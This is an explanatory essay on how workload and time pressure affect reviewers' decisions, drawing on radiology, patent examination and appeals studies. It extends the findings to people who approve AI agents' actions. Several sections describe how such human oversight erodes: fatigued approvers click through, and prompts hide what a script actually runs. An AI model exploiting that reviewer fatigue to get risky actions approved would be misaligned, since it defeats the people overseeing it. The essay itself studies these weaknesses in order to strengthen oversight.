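# Workload, time pressure and decision quality in professional reviewers

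## What counts as workload, and what counts as a worse decision

Professional reviewers are trained people who judge a stream of cases prepared by others, accepting, rejecting or flagging each one. Radiologists do this with scans, benefits judges with claims, patent examiners with applications and parole boards with prisoners' requests for release. Most work under time pressure or a quota. Researchers in medicine, psychology and law have long asked whether reviewers' decisions get worse as their workload rises.

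Organisations that use AI agents now also need to know how many approval requests one person can handle in a day. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task step by step, for example by running commands, editing files or moving data. Many organisations make a person approve the riskier steps before the agent takes them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second may well be less safe, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is primed to keep clicking "approve". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, advise organisations to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. They leave the figure to each organisation, which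 has little evidence to base it on except from older professions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports one direct measurement. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if the figures are accurate, the drop could reflect the number of prompts or the hours at the screen, and the testers may have become worse at recognising danger or merely less willing to refuse.

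### Five meanings of workload

If a reviewer works from eight to five, with an hour for lunch at noon, and decides 120 cases, her *time per case* is four minutes. Her *shift volume*, the number of cases she decides in one working shift, is 120. Her *time on task*, the time she has worked without a break, reaches four hours just before lunch and again at the end of the day. If she works 220 days a year, her *annual volume* is 26,400. Her *caseload*, the cases assigned to her over weeks or months including any backlog, might be 3,000.

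These quantities can change independently. If she took two short breaks and finished slightly later to make up for them, her longest stretch of time on task would halve and nothing else would change. Two extra hours at the same pace would raise her shift volume to 150 and leave her time per case at four minutes. If her manager wanted 160 cases in the original eight hours, she would have three minutes for each. A three-day week would cut her annual volume by two-fifths without changing the days she worked. Her backlog could double without changing her daily work.

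Something similar happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears American veterans' appeals over benefits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in its testimony *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that the Board decided around 100,000 appeals a year from fiscal year 2020 through 2022, while the number of pending cases grew by about 20%. The Board's workload therefore rose sharply if measured by caseload, but hardly at all if measured by decisions issued.

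The meanings of workload also differ in whether we should expect more work to help or harm decisions. Annual volume partly measures practice, so a higher volume may help. Rogers, Bradley and colleagues (2012) note in *Film-reading workload in the West Midlands* that the British breast screening programme requires its readers to report at least 5,000 cases a year and sets no maximum. Over three years, readers in that region each reported between 35 and 49,053 cases. If the busiest readers turned out to be the most accurate, that would not justify adding forty cases to a single shift.

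Counting cases or hours leaves out how heavy the work is. *Radiologist burnout* defines workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports a fourfold rise between 2006 and 2020, measured in relative value units, which weight examinations by the work they take. Hours have also proved a weak proxy. After American regulators capped the working hours of trainee doctors, several notable studies could not conclusively show that outcomes improved. *Beyond duty hours* hypothesizes that what happens during those hours also matters. The problem is, if anything, worse with agents, since permission to list a folder and permission to alter a production database each count as one approval.

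### Two ways to miss more

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are bad, a *prevalence* of 5%. A fresh reviewer catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good ones. Her *sensitivity*, the share of bad cases she catches, is 90%, and her *false-alarm rate*, the share of good cases she wrongly flags, is 10%. In a later, comparable set of 1,000 cases, she catches only 40 of the 50 bad ones. Her sensitivity has dropped to 80%, but we can't tell what went wrong without also knowing her false-alarm rate for that set.

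Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, explains why. Every case leaves the reviewer with some impression of how bad it looks. Bad cases look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. She flags a case when the impression passes her *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence she wants before flagging. Her *discrimination* is how well she tells bad from good wherever that threshold lies, and its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

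d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The fresh reviewer's d′ is therefore 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. A reviewer who could not tell the groups apart would score 0. (Psychologists often call d′ itself "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the medical use of the word.)

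| Reviewer | Bad cases caught, of 50 | Good cases flagged, of 950 | d′ | Share of decisions correct | Share of cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 45 | 95 | 2.6 | 90% | 86% |
| Later, threshold has shifted | 40 | 38 | 2.6 | 95% | 92% |
| Later, discrimination has fallen | 40 | 190 | 1.7 | 80% | 77% |

In the second row, she can still tell good from bad as well as before but wants more evidence before she flags anything, while in the third she confuses the two more often. She lets through ten bad cases instead of five in both rows, so the harm from missed cases is the same, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who has become reluctant to flag may respond to new instructions, while one who has become worse at telling good from bad probably needs rest, more time or better information. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as their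 shift goes on, that the usual cause is a change in threshold, and that the remedies introduced in response would fail if the problem were discrimination.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure here. It rises in the second row even though the reviewer misses twice as many bad cases, because good cases are much more common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example with equal numbers of each kind, in which two people with the same d′ of 2.0 score 84% and 74% correct only because one says yes more readily.

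Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for its testers, so no one can compute their d′. The published figures are consistent with either a shift in threshold or a drop in d′. If the testers wrongly refused 3% of safe commands early in a session and 0.5% later, the fall from 17% to 5% would be purely a shift in threshold, with d′ staying at about 0.9. If the false-alarm rate instead stayed at 3%, d′ would have dropped to about 0.2.

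Discrimination also depends on what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, describes users who faced hundreds of prompts in a session, many of them uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approval authorises whatever code the script contains, and being well rested would not help a reviewer much in judging code the prompt doesn't show.

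The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if both groups of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and a researcher cannot check this from a single pair of rates. Small samples are a more practical problem. The difference between 45 and 40 catches out of 50 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, a researcher would need roughly 200 bad cases in each condition. At a prevalence of 5%, that means about 4,000 cases for the fresh reviewer and another 4,000 for the tired one.

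### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy rate

Many studies have only the share of cases that reviewers approved or granted, with no count of hits and false alarms. That share depends on the reviewer's discrimination, her threshold and the cases themselves. If prevalence fell from 5% to 1%, the fresh reviewer in the table would approve 89% of cases instead of 86%, even with the same discrimination and threshold. At 5% prevalence, she would still approve exactly 86% if she caught only 25 of the 50 bad cases and wrongly flagged 115 good ones, but her discrimination would be much worse, with a d′ of about 1.2.

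In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed changes to open-source software that AI agents had submitted. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half, and written comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so a general drift towards leniency does not explain the rise. The researchers lean towards habituation, meaning that reviewers stopped looking as hard. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and they concede that they did not measure code quality directly. They also argue that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does, but the two increase together within one person's record and are difficult to separate.

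The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Reflexive clicking would produce a rate like that, but so would careful review if nearly every command were safe. The planted commands are much better evidence of how carefully users review.

Grant rates in courts and parole hearings can be evidence of inconsistent decisions. If cases were heard in random order and judges still granted more requests at nine than at noon, they were treating similar cases differently, which is a fault in itself. This would not establish whether the judges were too generous at nine or too harsh at noon.

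### Yardsticks for a good decision

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which cases were truly bad. The best evidence is what happens later, such as a cancer that appears a year after a clear scan. This evidence is slow to arrive, and when a reviewer blocks a command or a board refuses parole, usually no one learns what would have happened otherwise. An organisation can avoid the wait with *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known answers slipped into the normal stream. Reid and colleagues recommend them for agent approval. They also suggest having people decide past real cases with ample time, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under normal load. Seeded cases have to resemble real ones, however, and using many of them would lead reviewers to expect more bad cases.

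Researchers often use a second reader instead. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) compared radiographers' comments on images with the radiologists' reports. If both miss the same fracture, this method counts the radiographer's reading as correct. Individual readers can also differ widely. *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?* had ten clinicians assess the same 128 cases after a training course. Measured against a radiologist, their sensitivity ranged from 62% to 94%, and the share of patients without pneumonia they correctly cleared ranged from 30% to 89%.

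Courts and agencies rely on appeals and internal quality review, which give very different pictures of the Board of Veterans' Appeals. For fiscal year 2022, the Board reported 91.9% accuracy under its newer appeals process, after staff attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts. Yet from 2019 through 2022, the court that reviews its decisions sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. These figures can both be right because they measure different things. GAO explains that the attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable". The court saw only decisions that a dissatisfied veteran had contested, and about three-quarters of its recorded reasons for returning a case concerned the Board's explanation of its findings. Neither figure, then, measures the share of veterans who got the wrong decision. An older audit, *Veterans' Benefits*,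 found that the Board was understating its accuracy because it then counted format errors that no court would have acted on.

The remaining measure is disagreement. Researchers give the same cases to several reviewers and count how often their answers differ, without needing to know the right answers. This measures only consistency, since ten reviewers can agree on a mistake. Reviewers may also disagree only because they have different thresholds for calling something safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label 125 agent actions. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight, but human reviewers of agents will surely differ in how much risk they accept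 too.

### How a study of workload can mislead

Even with a sound measure, a researcher can find an effect of load where none exists, or miss a real one. An *artifact* is a pattern caused by how cases were ordered, selected or counted, rather than by the reviewer's state. Four problems often lead to these errors.

Cases may not arrive in random order. If a clerk schedules the straightforward applications first, approvals will fall over the morning no matter how alert the reviewer is. Critics have raised this objection to the best-known study of parole hearings.

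The timing of breaks may depend on the cases. Suppose that approvals take fifteen minutes and refusals five, and that a reviewer with ten minutes left before lunch starts only cases she can finish. Her last case before lunch will then always be a refusal. Statisticians would call this *selective dropout*, because one kind of case is less likely to appear late in a session.

Cases and working conditions may also be different on busy days. During a winter surge, a hospital gets sicker patients as well as more of them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists staff shortages, inexperience, inadequate equipment and poor lighting alongside excess workload as possible causes of error, and several of these could easily occur together.

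Finally, people find only some errors, and the share they find may vary with load. Suppose reviewers make 10 errors per thousand cases in quiet weeks, and colleagues later find 60% of them. In busy weeks the reviewers make 15, and their colleagues, who are equally busy, find 40%. The records will show six errors per thousand cases in both quiet and busy weeks.

Randomised trials guard best against these problems. When researchers randomly assign reviewers forty or eighty cases, workload no longer varies systematically with the season, staffing or type of case. But trials can be unrealistic. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and had no stake in the code. Anthropic also does not say how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear, and testers who had reached fifty prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The decline from 17% to 5% is therefore less certain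 than the overall figure of 13.6%.

Natural experiments come next, in which chance or an administrative rule assigns cases or conditions during ordinary work. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used one at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where for nearly fifteen years staff randomly picked 5–10% of draft decisions for a quality check. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases, they found that the check had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The random selection varied the checking rather than the workload, but a rota that assigns cases without regard to their content can also provide a natural experiment.

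Comparisons of the same reviewer at different times, like that of Yu and colleagues, remove differences between people but leave in everything else that changes over time. Comparisons between reviewers are weaker. Rogers and colleagues grouped 47 film-readers by volume and included only those who had stayed for the full three years, so anyone who left sooner was missing, and good readers may take on more work. Simple correlations between average load and average accuracy, such as the one Brown and colleagues set out to calculate from a year of hospital data, are the weakest of the observational designs.

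Simulations should be left out of the ranking. Turan assumes a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional case, down to a minimum of 20%. In that model, sending every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending only some. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and has not yet been tested on real people.

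Even a study with a strong design needs a good measure of decision quality. If researchers randomly assigned reviewers to light and heavy days but recorded only how many cases each reviewer approved, they could be confident that load had changed the reviewers' behaviour without knowing whether the reviewers had approved more bad cases.

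## Time per case: what is lost when reviewers must go faster

Managers control time per case more directly than any other part of workload, since a daily quota more or less fixes it. Reducing it is also the most obvious way workload can make decisions worse, because a reviewer with less time sees less of each case. How much worse her decisions become depends on what she would have found with more time.

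### What the missing minutes would have found

Imagine a reviewer looking for one flaw hidden in a long file, such as a small tumour in a CT scan. Search theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of wartime hunts for submarines, gives a simple formula for the chance that she has found it after t minutes:

P(detect) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

τ (tau) is the average time she would need if she kept looking until she found the flaw. The formula mainly assumes that her chance of finding it in the next second is the same whether she has just started or has been looking for ten minutes. If τ is one minute, that chance is about one in sixty, so each second leaves about 59/60 of the remaining flaws hidden. Multiplying by that fraction every second produces the exponential. The formula also assumes that she recognises the flaw as soon as she looks at it, that she doesn't tire, and that all flaws are equally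 hard to find.

With τ at one minute, she catches 63% of flaws in one minute, 86% in two and 95% in three. Cutting her time from three minutes to two nearly triples the share of flaws she misses, from 5% to 14%, though her catch rate falls by only nine percentage points. Cutting it to one minute raises the share she misses to 37%.

Whether she should slow down depends on what happens to the cases she doesn't reach. Suppose she has one hour and 60 waiting cases, of which six are bad:

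| Time per case | Cases reviewed | Bad cases caught | Bad cases reviewed but missed | Bad cases never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

If unreviewed cases go ahead anyway, the reviewer does the most good by giving every case one minute. If cases wait until someone reviews them, rushing shortens the queue but lets through 2.2 bad cases instead of 0.1.

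Real reviewers depart from this curve in several ways. One reason is that flaws vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of them take ten seconds to find on average and the other half take five minutes. In one minute, a reviewer would catch nearly all the obvious flaws and 18% of the subtle ones, or 59% of the total. A second minute would bring her only to 66%. A small loss from hurrying therefore does not show that she is catching nearly everything.

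Skilled reviewers also spend their time where problems are likely, which makes the first seconds unusually productive. In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed doctors chest X-rays and electrocardiograms for between 175 milliseconds and one second. The doctors identified 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal electrocardiograms. That is impressive for such a brief look, but missing about a fifth of abnormal X-rays would be too many for a hospital.

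Extra time can also stop being useful. A doctor who has never learned what a rare disease looks like won't recognise it even after an hour. When researchers tracked radiology trainees searching an image, the findings they reported towards the end were more often false alarms than real abnormalities.

In many cases, the reviewer's main task is to weigh evidence she can already see rather than to find something hidden. In psychologists' accumulation models, each moment of inspection yields a noisy clue, and the reviewer keeps a running total until it convinces her or her time runs out. The noise partly cancels as the clues add up, so in the simplest version d′ grows with the square root of time. Suppose a reviewer takes four minutes per case, catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. With two minutes per case, and her threshold still midway between the two groups, she would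 catch 82% and wrongly flag 18%. With one minute, the figures would be 74% and 26%.

Reviewers who hurry a search therefore miss things, and hurrying the weighing of evidence leads to both misses and false alarms. In practice, which error increases often depends on what the reviewer is supposed to do when she runs out of time and is still unsure. American patent law sets a clear rule for this situation.

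### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The strongest field evidence on time per case comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that gave them less time for each application.

A patent examiner reads the application, searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications that bear on whether the invention is new) and writes to the applicant accepting or rejecting the claims. This takes about nineteen hours on average. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so she must grant one unless she can state a reason not to. Granting also takes less work, because an approval needs essentially no justification. Time pressure should therefore lead her to grant more patents that she should have rejected.

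The Patent Office allots hours by technical field and pay grade, and enforces them through a quota it checks every two weeks. An examiner of artificial intelligence applications gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7, near the bottom of the scale, and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allotment drops from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Each promotion cuts the allotted time by roughly 10–15%.

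Promoted examiners are also more experienced, and the ones who reach the top may have been unusual from the start. Frakes and Wasserman accounted for differences between examiners by comparing each examiner only with herself at other grades. They could separate the effect of experience because promotions don't follow a fixed timetable. From GS-12 upwards, examiners often spend several years at one grade, gaining experience while their time allotment stays the same. Supervisors also hand out applications within a technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners shouldn't be getting easier ones. To check this, the researchers looked at two traits that examiners can't influence: whether the applicant had already filed in Europe and Japan, and whether it was a large organisation. The share of applications with each trait didn't change much as examiners were promoted.

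Across nearly 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners, the grant rate rose with every promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after accounting for years of service. Both differences are large relative to the average grant rate of 68%.

Experience alone had a different effect. Grant rates rose by 7 or 8 points in an examiner's first few years, held steady, then returned to their starting level by fourteen years. Within the higher grades, the rate jumped on promotion and eventually fell again. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14 had grant rates over 5 points lower than when they first reached that grade. These declines are hard to explain if examiners simply grow more lenient with age. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, until the next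 promotion leaves them less time to do so.

The share of rejections made for obviousness, about 45% on average, also fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. These rejections take longer than others because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier sources. Examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of a patent's cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5 percentage points, though only by 2 after allowing for experience. This is a crude measure of searching because it covers only successful applications.

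The extra grants may have been mistakes, or GS-7 examiners may have been wrongly refusing good inventions. To find out, Frakes and Wasserman took about 172,000 American patents whose applicants had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which use similar standards and spend considerably more on each application. If the extra grants were sound, the foreign offices should have accepted patents from GS-14 examiners as often as patents from GS-7 examiners. The chance that both offices accepted a patent was 7 percentage points lower for GS-14 examiners than for GS-7 examiners, a relative drop of about 16%.

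The extra patents must have been weaker than that figure suggests, because an examiner at GS-14 would have granted most of her patents at GS-7 too. If one in five patents was extra, for example, the extra ones would have to be 35 percentage points less likely to succeed abroad to lower the average by 7 points.

The foreign test is persuasive evidence that hurried examiners granted weaker patents, but it can't show whether they lowered their standards or became worse at telling good applications from bad, since either would let weak patents through. They also searched less, which suggests that they at least had less information to judge with. Because the test covers only applications that the US office granted, it doesn't show whether hurried examiners also refused more good ones.

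The most serious rival explanation is reduced supervision. Examiners gain the authority to sign off some decisions alone partway through GS-13, and all decisions at GS-14, so they may have slackened once nobody was checking. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no such authority, though Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might informally relax their checks at lower grades too. Slackening also wouldn't easily explain why obviousness rejections fell most, or why grant rates came down again some years after a promotion. Less time per case is still the better explanation, though some of the 10 to 19 points could come from other things that change with a promotion.

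They estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets, the Patent Office would issue 40,000–45,000 fewer patents a year. It would also need more examiners, or its backlog would grow. By their rough calculation, the savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra payroll.

### Radiologists at double speed

Experiments can vary reading time directly, but those on radiologists have been very small. In one pilot, five radiologists each read twelve CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another twelve, of similar complexity, twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, but the true increase in the rate of major misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. One of the five did no worse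 at double speed. The result makes it likely that doubling the speed does some harm, but it gives a hospital almost no help in deciding how fast radiologists can safely read.

A rise in misses also doesn't show whether false alarms rose or fell. When fourteen radiologists reported three batches of thirty images at different speeds, they raised fewer false alarms under time pressure, which would be expected if they had become more reluctant to flag anything. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept it up. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, published by Radiology Business, reports an analysis by Muroff and Berlin, who found that many papers on the subject rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. They consider such small samples acceptable in a pilot but a poor basis for claims about radiologists in general.

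In records of ordinary work, by contrast, errors do not at first appear to come with faster reporting. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London teaching hospital, who took 57 scans on which a colleague had missed something. He matched each to a scan of the same type that the same colleague had reported correctly at a similar time of day. CT scans took an average of 25.8 minutes to report when something was missed and 25.0 minutes when the report was correct. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes respectively.

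With only 27 pairs of CT scans and times that varied widely, these averages are compatible with radiologists having spent anywhere from eight minutes less to nearly ten minutes more on the scans they got wrong. A more serious problem is that nobody told these radiologists to hurry, so they presumably spent longer on scans they found hard, where misses are also likely. That would hide any harm from going too fast.

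### Doctors who feel hurried and doctors who are

Being short of time and feeling short of time usually go together, so a study that finds harm may not show which one caused it. Alqahtani's doctoral thesis reports three experiments that help separate the two. In each, trainee doctors in Riyadh diagnosed eight written cases. After every case, the computer told half the doctors that they were falling behind schedule, whatever their actual pace, while the others worked without that pressure. Two experts scored each diagnosis as 1, 0.5 or 0.

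| Doctors | Seconds per case, under pressure | Seconds per case, no pressure | Average score, under pressure | Average score, no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 144 | 156 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 42 | 96 | 152 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 75 | 86 | 182 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

In the first experiment in *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016), the warnings barely changed the doctors' pace, and their accuracy stayed the same. Doctors in the later experiments received more insistent messages, sped up considerably and made more mistakes. This suggests that pressure does harm by making people cut their time, although the first group may not have felt much pressure. The loss of accuracy also did not closely match the cut in time, since doctors in the second experiment spent 37% less time and lost 18 points of accuracy,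 while those in the third spent 53% less and lost only 9.

In the third experiment, doctors under time pressure also reported more stress and recalled considering fewer plausible alternatives to their final diagnosis. Alqahtani concludes that stress and the shortage of alternatives explain the effect of pressure on accuracy. However, the statistical model behind that conclusion didn't include accuracy, because the doctors had made their diagnoses before anyone measured their stress or the alternatives they recalled. In the model, stress didn't explain the shortage of alternatives, so lost thinking time is the more likely cause.

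A more direct test varied the time limit and the feeling of time pressure separately. Forty-two American trainees diagnosed challenging written cases under either a generous or a tight time limit, and the instructions told them, sometimes falsely, that they would or wouldn't have enough time. They got 47% of cases right under the generous limit and 39% under the tight one. Being told they wouldn't have enough time made them feel more pressed but had no significant effect on accuracy.

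Although the overall result points to the actual time limit, the tight limit lowered scores only among trainees who believed they were short of time. They scored 49% under the generous limit and 34% under the tight one, while trainees who believed they had enough time scored 45% under both. With about 80 answers in each condition, this pattern could be chance, and the statistical test for it was not significant. Still, it is too early to tell managers that only the actual time allowed matters and that constant reminders about the queue are harmless.

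Other experiments have found no loss of accuracy even when doctors did speed up. Norman and colleagues, whose work Alqahtani discusses, asked one group of trainees to be quick and another to be careful. The quick group spent about 30% less time and was just as accurate. Alqahtani points out that both groups got only 44–45% of the cases right, so the cases may have been too hard for extra time to help. The quick group's instructions also stressed accuracy, and doctors who can choose where to save time will presumably save it where accuracy suffers least.

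Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave some emergency doctors 62 seconds to read each case and let others take as long as they liked. The limit did not significantly affect whether doctors listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, among their three most likely diagnoses. But only 39 doctors took part, and the comparison used a single case, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect. Among the doctors who listed the clot, those under time pressure were more likely to put it first. Hurrying may make doctors settle on their leading suspicion, which helped here because the suspicion was right.

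Schmidt, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of context on diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed 43 experiments on what sways doctors' diagnoses and called the findings on time pressure conflicting. They do conflict, but less than they appear to. Time pressure has done little measurable harm when it didn't reduce the time doctors spent on a case. Less time seems to matter most when the lost time would have changed the diagnosis, which excludes cases that doctors recognise at once and cases they could never solve.

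### Fast reviewers and hurried reviewers

A common objection is that the fastest reviewers are often the best. Experts recognise patterns that novices have to work out, so skill can raise both speed and accuracy. If so, a manager might see from a department's figures that the quick reviewers make fewer errors and conclude that working quickly is safe.

The search formula shows why measuring how hurrying affects accuracy requires changing one reviewer's time, not comparing fast reviewers with slow ones. Suppose τ is 30 seconds for an expert and two minutes for a novice. The expert catches 95% of flaws when she spends 90 seconds on each case, while the novice catches 78% in three minutes. The expert is faster and more accurate because she is more skilled, but if her manager halves her time to 45 seconds, her catch rate also drops to 78%.

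Comparing time and accuracy across cases is misleading in a similar way. In Alqahtani's first experiment, doctors spent nearly twice as long on the complex cases as on the straightforward ones and scored about 0.25 on them, compared with 0.80 on the others. They took longer and scored lower because the complex cases were harder, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better by answering sooner.

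The patent study is especially valuable because it followed the same examiners over time. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat compared different examiners at one point in time and found that grant rates rose with experience. Frakes and Wasserman showed that promotions and differences between generations of examiners probably explained most of that pattern.

Skill and speed may go together less reliably than the objection requires. *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students* cites evidence going back to 1921 that students who finish an exam late do as well on average as those who finish early, provided that everyone has enough time. If the examiner stops the exam early, the slow students look less able than they are. Students aren't professional reviewers, but a common time limit could also make a careful reviewer look less able. In the example above, a limit of 90 seconds would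 leave the expert at 95% and cut the novice from 78% to 53%.

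## How many cases a radiologist reads, per shift and per year

Hospitals usually give a radiologist a list of scans to read in a shift rather than a set number of minutes for each scan, so managers tend to watch the number of scans per shift. A longer list can mean less time for each scan, a longer day or both. But over a year, reading more scans gives the radiologist more practice, which could make her better at it.

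### Busy shifts contain more errors, but also more scans

One of the largest studies of shift volume, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), analysed a teleradiology practice's quality records for 2015, which covered 2,922,377 examinations. The practice's radiologists read scans remotely and wrote preliminary reports. Another radiologist's review or the practice's own quality checks then identified disagreements, and a committee decided which were real and serious enough to count as major.

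The committee confirmed 4,294 major discrepancies, about one in every 680 examinations (0.15%). Shifts with at least one major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. They also differed significantly in length from shifts without one, and the researchers associate longer shifts with more discrepancies. Radiologists who had worked more days in a row seemed to have more major discrepancies, but the trend was not statistically significant.

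The gap between 119 and 68 is weaker evidence than it looks that being busy makes radiologists more error-prone, because a shift with more examinations has more chances for an error. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 examinations, the other half have 120, and every examination carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk of error. Six out of seven errors will happen on the busy shifts. The average shift will have 70 examinations, and the average shift with an error will have about 106.

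There is a simple formula for how large this effect should be. If shifts average m examinations with a standard deviation of s, and every examination is equally risky, then:

average volume of shifts with an error ≈ m + s²/m

At the teleradiology practice, m was 67.6 and s was 60.2, so the formula gives about 121. The true figure would be slightly lower because a few shifts had more than one discrepancy. The observed average was 119. The difference in volume is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if a radiologist were no more likely to misread a scan on a busy shift than on a quiet one.

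High volume could still increase the risk of error. Busy shifts may include more plain X-rays, which are quick to read and perhaps easier to get right, and this could hide the increase. But Hanna and colleagues conclude that higher volumes are associated with more major discrepancies, and these figures show that only for discrepancies per shift, not necessarily for the rate per scan, which is what matters to a patient.

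They found that major errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average, and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If errors were spread evenly over a twelve-hour shift, the average would be six hours in. The number of scans read could explain this pattern by itself only if radiologists read far more scans late in a shift than early on.

Tiredness from the hours worked is one possible cause, but the tenth hour of a shift that starts in the evening also falls near dawn. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) found significantly higher rates of major discrepancies in scans read overnight. The difference may depend on the type of scan. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, reports rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, but 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and other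 CT.

### The case for a limit of 19 to 26 scans

A better approach is to divide the number of errors on shifts of each size by the number of scans read on those shifts. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* for CT and MRI scans, mostly of the brain and spine, at a large American teaching hospital. They conclude that a neuroradiologist should read no more than 19 to 26 scans per shift.

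The data covered 2014 to 2020 and the work of 16 neuroradiologists. The department looked for errors by reviewing every report that someone had later amended and by having the radiologist on duty check three examinations per shift, which a computer chose at random. Other neuroradiologists then had to agree that a suspected error was real. They confirmed 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations, and judged about 92% of them clinically significant.

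The researchers divided the shifts into two, three and then four groups by volume:

| Groups | Errors found per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| Two | 1.59 on shifts of 26 or fewer; 2.58 on shifts of 27 or more |
| Three | 1.34 on shifts of 19 or fewer; 1.88 for 20–28; 2.60 for 29 or more |
| Four | 1.59 on shifts of 24 or fewer; 2.44 for 25–66; 3.03 for 67–90; 2.07 for 91 or more |

The rate drops for the busiest shifts, but the researchers attribute this to the small number of such shifts.

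Two of the paper's most quotable figures are wrong. It states that the error rate on shifts of 67–90 examinations was 226% higher than on shifts of 19 or fewer. The rates were 3.03 and 1.34, so the higher rate was 226% of the lower, or 126% higher. The paper also suggests that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could cut errors by 57%. A fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%, and 57% is the share of errors that would remain. Even the corrected 126% slightly overstates the difference, because it compares the lowest rate from the three-group division with the highest from the four-group division.

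The underlying association is still substantial, but several features of the study make its size uncertain and the proposed limit more so.

The researchers chose the boundaries to fit the data. For the two-group division, they tried every possible cutoff and kept the one that gave the most statistically significant result. For the other divisions, they searched in steps of four and ten. Choosing cutoffs this way makes the reported p-values too small. It also tends to exaggerate the difference between groups, because chance will usually have widened the difference at the chosen cutoff.

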